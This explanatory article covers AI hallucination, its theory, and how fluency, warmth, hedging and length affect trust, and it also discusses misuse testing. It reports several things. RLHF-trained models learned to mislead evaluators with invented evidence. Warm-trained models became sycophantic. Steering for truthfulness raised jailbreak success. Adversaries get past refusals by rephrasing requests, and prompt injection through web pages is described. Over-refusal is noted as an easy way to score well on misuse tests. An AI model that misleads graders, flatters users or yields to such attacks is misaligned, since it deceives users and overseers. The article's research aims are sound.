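# Why polished AI answers are trusted when they are wrong, and how to test AI for accuracy and misuse throughout development

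## What fluency, accuracy and testing mean for an AI system

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce text in answer to questions and instructions. *Fluency* is how well written, complete and easy to read an answer is, whether or not it is true. *Accuracy* is the share of answers, or of single claims within answers, that are correct. Readers tend to take fluency as a sign of accuracy. They have some reason to do this with human writers, because a person who writes clearly and in detail about a topic has usually studied it. But a generative AI system can write just as well when it is wrong, so users need another way to check whether an answer is true, and developers need tests that an answer cannot pass just by being well written.

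### A finding that was not in the paper

Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, describes one such error in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026). In April 2026 he asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a research paper. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper with Kirsten Jack and knew it contained no such finding. The summary also gave the paper's year as 2019 instead of 2018.

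*Rhyme and reason*, by Illingworth and Jack, reports on poetry workshops about environmental change that they ran with two British charities, one for people with mental health needs in Manchester and one for asylum seekers and refugees in Bristol. They then chose five of the poems and interpreted them at length. They did not measure anyone's memory, and they state outright that they were not trying to demonstrate any change in behaviour. The study had no measured outcome and nothing to compare one with, so the invented finding of a 27% improvement was wrong about the kind of study as well as the number.

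The summary was well written. Illingworth says it sounded as confident as an abstract, and that a precise percentage makes a sentence "feel checked". When a human author gives one, somebody has usually counted something, but a language model can produce "27%" as easily as "somewhat".

Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his own. He writes that he could not have spotted such an error from the summary alone if the paper had been somebody else's. Anyone could have caught it by spending a few minutes with the paper, which is free to read, but people mostly ask for a summary because they haven't read the paper and don't want to. Reading the summary carefully would not have shown that the 27% was wrong, because the evidence against it was in the paper and in what its authors knew.

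People with expertise in AI can still miss its errors. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) mentions a book about how AI reshapes reality in which the *New York Times* found several made-up or misattributed quotations. It also mentions a reporter covering AI who lost his job after publishing invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent. Both writers presumably knew that AI systems make things up, but that was not enough for them to identify the false quotations.

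One anecdote can't show how often this happens, and Illingworth adds that his results have improved a great deal since April. References to papers that do not exist have "pretty much stopped." He now sees overclaims, where the source is real but the summary goes beyond it, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. These are arguably harder to notice, because a reader who looks up the reference will find it. They also show why the definition of accuracy above allows two ways of counting. A summary with nine true statements and one invented one scores 90% if the tester counts individual claims, and zero if the tester counts only fully correct answers.

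### What a language model is, and how a product comes out of it

Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all run on language models. A language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. It adds one piece, usually a word or part of a word, then repeats the process on the lengthened text until the answer is complete. The estimates depend on a very large set of numbers called *weights*, which training adjusts each time the model's output differs from its target.

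That basic loop does not include looking up facts. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who also co-founded an AI company, told Axios that such systems are "plausibility engines" and not truth engines. This is a fair description of the starting point, because a model first learns to continue text in a likely way, and a likely continuation may be false. But it slightly oversimplifies, since developers also reward models for correct answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics and coding, and models get many facts right.

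A finished AI product contains much more than the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, divides development into six stages. Developers first gather text from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out some harmful material. During *pretraining*, the model learns from this material to predict text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no set way of behaving. *Post-training* then shapes how the model answers people. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or reward outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check.

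In the fourth stage, developers build the surrounding product. They write standing instructions that the model receives with every question, connect it to web search and other tools, and add filters that block harmful requests or answers. These additions turn a *model* into a *system*. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat window, web access and content filters. In the fifth stage, a company may release the system to its own staff, to paying customers or to the public. Some companies publish the model's weights, which they cannot later take back. In the sixth stage, people use the system while developers monitor its performance, collect complaints and keep changing it.

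In practice the stages overlap, and several companies may share them. A shop's customer service chatbot often runs on a model that another firm trained, so the chatbot's answers can change when the supplier updates the model, even if the shop changes nothing. Some stages are also much quicker to change than others. Repeating pretraining takes considerable planning, but an employee can rewrite the standing instructions in a minute, and that can also change what users read.

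### Errors, and what people do with them

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. (Some official documents call it *confabulation*.) In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) distinguishes hallucinations from human misinformation, which researchers usually trace to bias, motivated reasoning or a wish to deceive. A model has no such motive, and Shao argues that remedies which assume a human communicator with intentions do not fit it well. Her opening example is from February 2025, when Google's AI-written search answers presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. The definition covers both errors like this one, which had a satirical source, and Illingworth's 27%, which had no source.

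The word "unsupported" in the definition matters most for summaries. If a new experiment showed that poetry does improve memory by 27%, Claude's summary would still be wrong, because its claim was about what one paper had shown.

*Reliance* means acting on an AI answer or adopting it as one's own, and *overreliance* is reliance on an answer that is wrong. A journalist who had printed the 27% would have over-relied, while printing a correct summary would have been beneficial reliance. *Abstention* is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". If Claude had no access to the full text of the paper, it should have abstained. But a system that abstained from every question would be useless even though it never hallucinated, so accuracy tests should count wrong answers and missing answers separately.

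Developers compare models, or versions of one model, with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The person or model that decides whether each answer passes is the *grader*. Summaries are harder to grade than one-word answers. A grader who checked Claude's summary against *Rhyme and reason* would have failed it at once. A grader who saw only the summary would have been in the same position as any other reader, and might well have given it high marks.

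People tended to trust the output of automated systems without enough scrutiny long before chatbots existed, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Bengio and colleagues recount studies in aviation and in monitoring tasks that found users overlook problems the system fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. The bias also occurs with AI. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who were labelling material with AI assistance, participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when the correction took extra effort. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the screen design and whether anyone holds the user accountable. Automation bias differs from overreliance, which requires the accepted answer to be wrong, so a person who never checks does not over-rely if every answer happens to be right. Illingworth suspects that such runs of correct answers are part of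 the problem, because people who meet fewer mistakes stop looking for them.

### Honest users and dishonest ones

*Accuracy testing* checks whether a user who wants the truth gets it. *Misuse testing* checks whether a user who means harm gets useful help, for example with fraud, a cyberattack or a weapon. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish risks from malfunctions, where a system fails to work as intended, from risks from malicious use, where the system may work well but help someone do harm.

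A correct and complete answer is a success in an accuracy test. In a misuse test, the tester hopes for a refusal, and such an answer may be the worst possible result, because correct instructions for making a poison are more dangerous than garbled ones. Accuracy testers ask the questions that ordinary users would ask, while misuse testers have to imitate an adversary, who will rephrase a refused request or break it into innocent-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues report that both tactics still sometimes work.

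Some cases don't fit neatly under either accuracy or misuse. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a user's behalf) reads them and acts against the user's wishes. The attacker intends the harm but the user is honest, so a team that sorted its tests strictly by the user's intentions could easily leave this case out.

A single change to a model can affect the results of either kind of test, and sometimes it changes one result while the other stays the same or improves. This is an argument against giving the tests to separate teams on separate schedules, even though they differ enough that a company might reasonably do so.

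*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model became more accurate but less safe. The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They trained a small add-on on wrong answers to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with falsehood, then pushed the model in the opposite direction. At the strongest setting, its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded on another benchmark, AdvBench, rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. A milder push raised the two figures only slightly, to 15.6% and 2.2%. The researchers attribute the effect to components of the model that carry information about both falsehood and refusal. They also propose a training method that protects refusals,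 which suggests that developers can avoid the trade-off if they know to look for it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report the reverse case in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took real conversations, rewrote the AI's replies in a warmer tone with the same content, and trained five models on the result. On four sets of questions, covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user's message included a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the original models'. The warm models still refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as before, and their scores on two general benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, apart from one drop in the smallest model. Two of the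 models were also trained the same way with a cold tone and lost little or no accuracy, which suggests that retraining alone did not cause the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

A team that ran only misuse tests would have passed the warm models, and one that ran only TruthfulQA would have considered Mahmoud and colleagues' model an improvement. Both studies used models that are now old, and the size of either effect may be quite different in the systems of late 2026. The case for joint testing depends only on the possibility that a change made for one purpose affects something else, not on the size of the effect. A developer who is adjusting tone has no obvious reason to suspect a problem with the medical answers.

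Another reason to read the two results together is that the easiest way to do well on a misuse test is to refuse a great deal. A model that refused every question containing the word "virus" would look very safe, but it would also refuse a nurse who asks about the measles virus. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that requests with sensitive words often have a harmless purpose, such as teaching or detection, and that refusing them withholds true information from someone entitled to it. A team needs both scores for the same version to tell whether a model has become safer or just less willing to answer.

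One testing programme can still have several teams. Misuse tests need specialists in weapons or computer security, and some of the material must stay secret, while tests of medical accuracy need clinicians. All the teams must test exactly the same version of the system, including its standing instructions, and share a list of the changes that require all of them to retest.

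## Why language models write errors in good prose

Language models learn grammar and facts from the same text, but that text contains far more examples of grammar than of any one fact. Every English sentence shows how English word order works, while a person's birthday may appear in one obituary and nowhere else. A model will almost always write a well-formed date, but it cannot work out the right date if it wasn't in the text.

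In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both answers fit the letters and sound plausible. Claude named an investment fund and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange, although the fund's supposed name doesn't fit the initials.

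### Writing true statements and recognising them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, proves that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. The proof compares the task of writing valid statements with the task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors.

Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. One only has to pick a threshold and count the texts above it as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Their imagined sorting test consists half of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and half of errors picked at random. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

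error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training text. It measures the calibration of the model's internal probabilities, not of the confidence it states. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

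If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model has no information about it and, leaving aside "I don't know" for now, gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability is just below it. The sorter therefore rejects every date, including the true one. Since true statements make up half of the test, it is wrong half the time. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

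The same formula gives no reason to expect spelling errors. A model that has learned English easily separates "Greetings" from "Greatings", so its sorting error and the bound are both close to zero. The same round of pretraining can therefore produce a model that writes flawless sentences but is unreliable about people's birthdays.

### Facts that appear once

The training text gives some birthdays and not others. To estimate how often a question will concern a missing one, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is 20 in 100.

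In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then roughly 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthday the text never gave. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may well reproduce the birthdays that appeared once, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

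The "about" covers several corrections. With s for the share of training examples that are the only one of their kind, and N for the number of training examples, the full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For s = 20%, 364 wrong dates, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, this gives 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18.0%. With one million examples the bound drops to 7.7%, and with 10,000 the corrections exceed 20%, so it rules out nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method yields a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the 100-million case, so nobody could prove a much higher floor.

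These results rest on strong assumptions. They require each question to have one correct answer, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and only one way to write it. They also require questions to come up in the same proportions as in the training text, and that text to be free of errors. In reality, the answers to different questions are often related, since a person's name, for example, is some clue to where they were born. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when the training text contains errors or there are several ways to state a fact.

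Kalai and Vempala's first version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or the option of abstaining. It also counted some true statements as hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, in that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. The 2025 version can define errors as falsehoods instead.

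In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested how one-off facts, calibration and hallucination are related. The exact coefficients varied widely with the type and size of model and with the data, and the researchers rely only on the general pattern. The 20% is best read as a reason to expect more errors on rarer facts, not as a forecast for any product.

Invented references, for years a prominent kind of hallucination, don't fit this pattern. Authors publicise their work, so the title of a published article usually appears in many places, such as web pages, CVs and reference lists, and the bound would lead one to expect few errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie in how a neural network stores such facts, since a plain database of titles would be more reliable. This is plausible, but it means the theory of one-off facts explains only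 part of the problem.

The bound also applies only to models that are calibrated in the narrow sense, as pretrained models roughly are. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. A pretrained model can't behave like this because it imitates text in which people mostly state birthdays and seldom admit to not knowing them. Post-training could in principle change this. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, but training on human approval also has problems.

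### Training on human approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method rewards whatever raters approve of, so if they can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one that looks correct, it rewards both equally.

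Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the result in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions from a reading test called QuALITY, about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems from a set called APPS. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them the story and three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the chance to run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

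After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output, but the share of correct output barely changed. Wen and colleagues tested whether the errors had become more convincing by looking only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading test, evaluators accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. With a different reward model, trained on general preferences between chatbots, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, although the reward there came from two simple automatic tests that the researchers chose to mimic how people check code.

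The evaluators had not become careless, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output. But the model's prose had changed. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

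In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report a flaw in this experiment, which other researchers had cited as strong evidence that ordinary post-training makes errors more persuasive. They examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, without the story. The model being trained could rarely find the right answer and earned no extra reward for finding it, so it could improve its score only by arguing better.

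Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories, a newer model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at around 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly changed during training, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This suggests that the shortened stories explain much of the failure to learn, though the exact result also depended on other choices. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how readers would have judged the repaired model's remaining errors.

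*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that such cuts are common in training software, and that they kept the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters don't have time to check long documents. The second point has some force, since someone who rates a summary without opening the paper is in much the same position as that reward model. But the original paper did not mention either feature and presented its set-up as standard practice. Its results show that training on approval can teach persuasion when neither the model nor the grader has the evidence. It is unclear how often commercial training meets that condition. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users'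 reactions.

Raters may also be unsure what they prefer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to choose between texts and then secretly swapped their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Choices that people don't notice being swapped are a weak basis for training, though they are not necessarily random.

### Training for a warm tone

Developers can also make a model less accurate without training it on people's approval. In the Oxford experiment described in the previous section, five models trained to sound warm had error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The final version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. GPT-4o wrote the warm versions of the 3,667 replies used for training, and the researchers checked a random sample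 of 50 against the originals.

Errors rose most on medical questions (8.6 points) and common falsehoods (8.4), and less on conspiracy theories (5.4) and trivia (4.9). The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed deference to the model. Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors, but the gap was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. In the control experiment with a cold tone, which now covered three models, results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.

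The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, but the abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, and in a press statement Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe warmer chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate". These larger figures can only apply to the worse combinations of model, task and wording.

Researchers do not yet know why changing a model's tone affects its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to soften unwelcome truths, so a model that learns one habit from human text picks up the other. An example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) is consistent with this explanation. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models say the idea is a hoax, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response". That reply is polite and well formed, but it doesn't tell the user that coughing will not prevent a heart attack.

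Companies may have better ways to adjust tone than the simple retraining used here. But the problem has also appeared outside the laboratory. In 2025, OpenAI reversed a personality update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

### Search, longer reasoning and abstention

Kalai and colleagues say hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early chatbots. Search, reasoning and abstention have each contributed, and they reduce different kinds of errors.

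Search helps with the rare facts that pretraining handles worst. If a birthday appears in a single obituary, a system that finds the obituary can copy the date without having stored it. Axios reports, without giving figures, that grounding answers in documents has begun to raise accuracy, though not to 100%. Search can't find unpublished facts, such as an unlisted birthday. It can also find a bad source, as with Google's microscopic bees, and a model can still overstate what a good source contains.

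Longer reasoning helps when the model already has the information it needs, but in an awkward form. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered two or three. Language models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out intermediate steps, spelled the word, checked each letter and correctly counted one. The same method could not have produced a birthday the model didn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, but still hallucinates.

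A model can make fewer errors without knowing more if it declines to answer some questions. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. The later GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, though it was also correct slightly less often. Simply telling a model to answer only when it knows is less dependable. When Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

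A consistency check is one way to get more abstention from an existing model. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the share of all questions that each model answered correctly and wrongly. (The shares of wrong answers follow from two published scores and may be a point off because of rounding.)

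| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 3 to 13 points. This is probably a good trade for a user who would act on a wrong answer, while someone who can easily verify a guess may prefer to see it.

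### Are the remaining errors harder to notice?

The wrong answers that pass such a check are ones the model gave twice, so a user who asks the same question again will not catch most of them. This supports Axios's claim that AI systems now make fewer errors and that the remaining ones are more convincing. Axios cites experts and examples for this claim, but no measurements.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested four models on three sets of questions and found that automatic detectors had more trouble catching errors that a model repeated than errors that changed between attempts. This is true almost by definition for detectors that look for disagreement between answers, but it also held for a detector that tracked how a single answer formed.

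*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) covers questions about scientists that combine several facts. Models could give each fact correctly when asked for it alone and still get the combined question wrong. The researchers scored each error detector by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For a small Llama model, the best detector without outside evidence scored 0.66 on the full set, while a method that had access to the scientists' complete profiles scored 0.99. Such errors, like the invented 27% in the summary of the poetry paper, are hard to notice until the answer is compared with a source.

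There is less evidence about human readers. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students reported catching errors they could look up, such as false references. The researchers conclude that flawed reasoning tends to go unnoticed. That is likely, but students cannot report errors they missed, and the study did not compare older and newer systems.

The claim also confuses how hard the typical error is to notice with how many errors a reader accepts. Suppose an old system made 20 errors in 100 answers, 12 obvious and 8 subtle, and a new one makes 2 obvious errors and 6 subtle ones in the same number of answers. The typical error has become harder to notice, since the subtle share has risen from 40% to 75%. But a reader who catches every obvious error and no subtle ones now accepts 6 errors instead of 8. That reader is worse off only if the better record leads them to check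 less, or if training has made the subtle errors more persuasive, as Wen and colleagues believed they had found.

The first half of the claim, that errors have become fewer, has good support. The second half is plausible and has some support from detectors, but none of these studies measured it in people over time. To measure it, researchers would have to show known errors from an older and a newer system to the same kind of readers under the same time limit. Wen and colleagues' human study comes close to this design, and researchers could repeat it with current models and uncut stories.

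## How presentation changes what readers believe

Until readers check an AI answer, they have to judge it partly by how easily it reads, how sure it sounds, how long it is and whether it cites anything. Psychologists studied such presentation cues long before chatbots existed. More recently, researchers have tested their effects in AI answers, often by changing one cue and keeping the content the same.

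### Why ease and confidence seem like signs of truth

*Processing fluency* is how easily a person takes in information. It is distinct from the fluency of the text itself, though well-written text usually produces it. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often.

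The usual explanation is that people mistake ease of reading for familiarity. Statements they have met before are easy to take in, and those they have met often are more likely to be true than ones they have never heard. When a new statement is easy to take in only because the type is clear or the wording simple, people don't notice the cause, so the statement seems familiar and therefore plausible. Repetition works in much the same way. People tend to rate a claim as truer the second time they see it, which psychologists call the *truth effect*. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, counts this effect among the human weaknesses that combine with the training of language models to give readers the impression that a model is deceiving them.

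The effect of repetition has held up well, but the effect of legible type is less certain because later experiments have not always found it. A page of medical advice also gives readers much more to consider, besides how easily it reads, than a one-line statement about a Chilean town does. The 1999 experiment is best taken as evidence that ease of reading can affect judgements of truth when people have little else to go on.

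People also tend to take confidence as a sign of competence, a habit known as the *confidence heuristic*. This is often reasonable with human advisers, because a doctor who answers without hesitation has probably seen the problem before, and a financial adviser who is repeatedly sure and wrong will lose clients. Neither reason applies to a chatbot in the same way. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new problem for those strategies.

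Some people are wary of machines because of what Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, call the *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines are mechanistic, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions as people can. Someone with this belief may hesitate to trust what a program says about a cancer treatment. But a chatbot that responds to the user's own question in a natural way seems less like a machine, so the user may become less careful. Other people assume that AI is always more objective and accurate than a person, and Liao and Sundar designed part of their experiment to counter that assumption.

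### Conversational and warm tone

To test the effect of conversation, Liao and Sundar told 477 people online that they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a prepared list, and the assistant replied with false information in a style that was either more or less conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a report from Penn State University. Participants who got the more conversational replies found the information more credible, and the negative machine heuristic was weaker among them. (The experiment also varied whether people could check the claims.)

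The researchers assigned the styles at random, so the difference in credibility can be attributed to style. It is less certain that people's wariness of machines explains the difference, because the researchers measured wariness but did not assign it. Something else about the conversational replies could have affected both wariness and trust.

Every reply in the experiment was also false, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or just more likely to believe any answer. The difference matters to a company choosing a style, because a style that also helped people accept correct medical advice would have a benefit to weigh against the harm of making false advice more believable.

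Warmth can have a similar effect. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warm tone made people searching for information with a chatbot agree more with its incorrect answers, mainly when they were uncertain. In the Oxford experiments described earlier, training models to be warm also made them wrong more often, so users of a warm chatbot may see more errors and be more inclined to accept each one.

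But friendliness does not always make people more gullible. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot and found that they were less susceptible to its errors when it was polite.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that a warm tone could make a chatbot less persuasive. They asked 407 people in the UK to consider a plan for flood barriers in an invented city. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They did both again after talking to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

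The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but in four styles. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm tone included greetings, emojis and praise for the participant's questions. It explained the arguments either in general terms or with analogies from the participant's own job, studies or hobbies.

The neutral assistant without personal analogies lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and personal analogies alone each reduced this effect by about 7 points on the 100-point scale. When the assistant used both, it was about as persuasive as when it used neither (3.6 points less, which could easily be chance). People's decisions hardly depended on the style. In each of the four groups, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it.

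No group reconsidered the budget without talking to the assistant, so some people may have changed their minds because they had more time to think. But only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget switched to accepting it, which suggests that the arguments caused most of the changes. Since the scenario was fictional and had no correct answer, these decisions count as reliance but not as overreliance.

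The results on tone may conflict partly because "warm", "polite" and "conversational" mean different things in different experiments. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent in a formal setting, and that praise and personal references looked like attempts to persuade. They did not test either explanation. They point out that participants rated even the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.49 on a seven-point scale, above the midpoint, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly assistant with a very friendly one. Trust may well rise when a stiff tone becomes natural, and fall when compliments and emojis are added to a natural tone. That would fit most of these findings, but none of the experiments covered the whole range of tones.

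### Hedges, emphasis and plain statements

A model can also express the same answer with more or less confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) isolated the effect of this wording by hiding the answers. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as what the capital of Malawi is, and only the start of the AI's reply, for example "It is most likely". They then chose whether to use the AI's answer or look it up themselves later.

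The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person judged 30 replies in that language and 30 in English, so the researchers could compare the same person's reactions in both. They also tested models in Mandarin, but left it out of the experiment with people because the models produced hardly any weak hedges in it.

In all four languages, people relied more on emphatic wording, such as "It is definitely", than on moderate or weak wording. To estimate how often this would lead someone to rely on a wrong answer, the researchers multiplied the share of emphatic replies that people chose to use by the share of a model's emphatic answers that were wrong. The results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were as follows.

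| Language | Emphatic replies people chose to use | Emphatic answers that were wrong | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column is a rough guide. The first two figures come from different tests, with geography questions for the people and exam questions in 57 subjects for the model. Multiplying them also assumes that people use wrong emphatic answers as readily as right ones. Participants couldn't see the answers, so they had little way to tell which were wrong, but real users can see them and will recognise some of the errors. The error rates are also out of date, though how people react to "definitely" has probably changed less.

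The same hedge can mean different things in different languages. Hedging is more common in Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese. When researchers asked it to express its confidence, 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak. Yet the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, presumably because they learn little about a speaker's certainty from a routine "I think". A developer who tested a hedge only on English speakers would overestimate its effect in Japanese.

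Rathi and colleagues report that people rely more on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", than on emphatic ones, as earlier research also found. One possible reason is that people rarely say they are certain of something obvious, so adding "definitely" to "The capital is Lilongwe" may suggest that the answer was in doubt. Language models seldom express either doubt or certainty unless asked to, so people usually get the plain wording they rely on most.

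### Length and extreme certainty

In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of longer explanations. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence and called the difference the *calibration gap*. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

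In a live conversation, length is harder to separate from the other things that make an argument convincing. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people take a ten-question quiz for money. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a partner who tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned more for succeeding. Claude was more persuasive than the human partners, especially when arguing for wrong answers. People went along with 46% of Claude's attempts to steer them to a wrong answer, compared with 35% of the humans' attempts.

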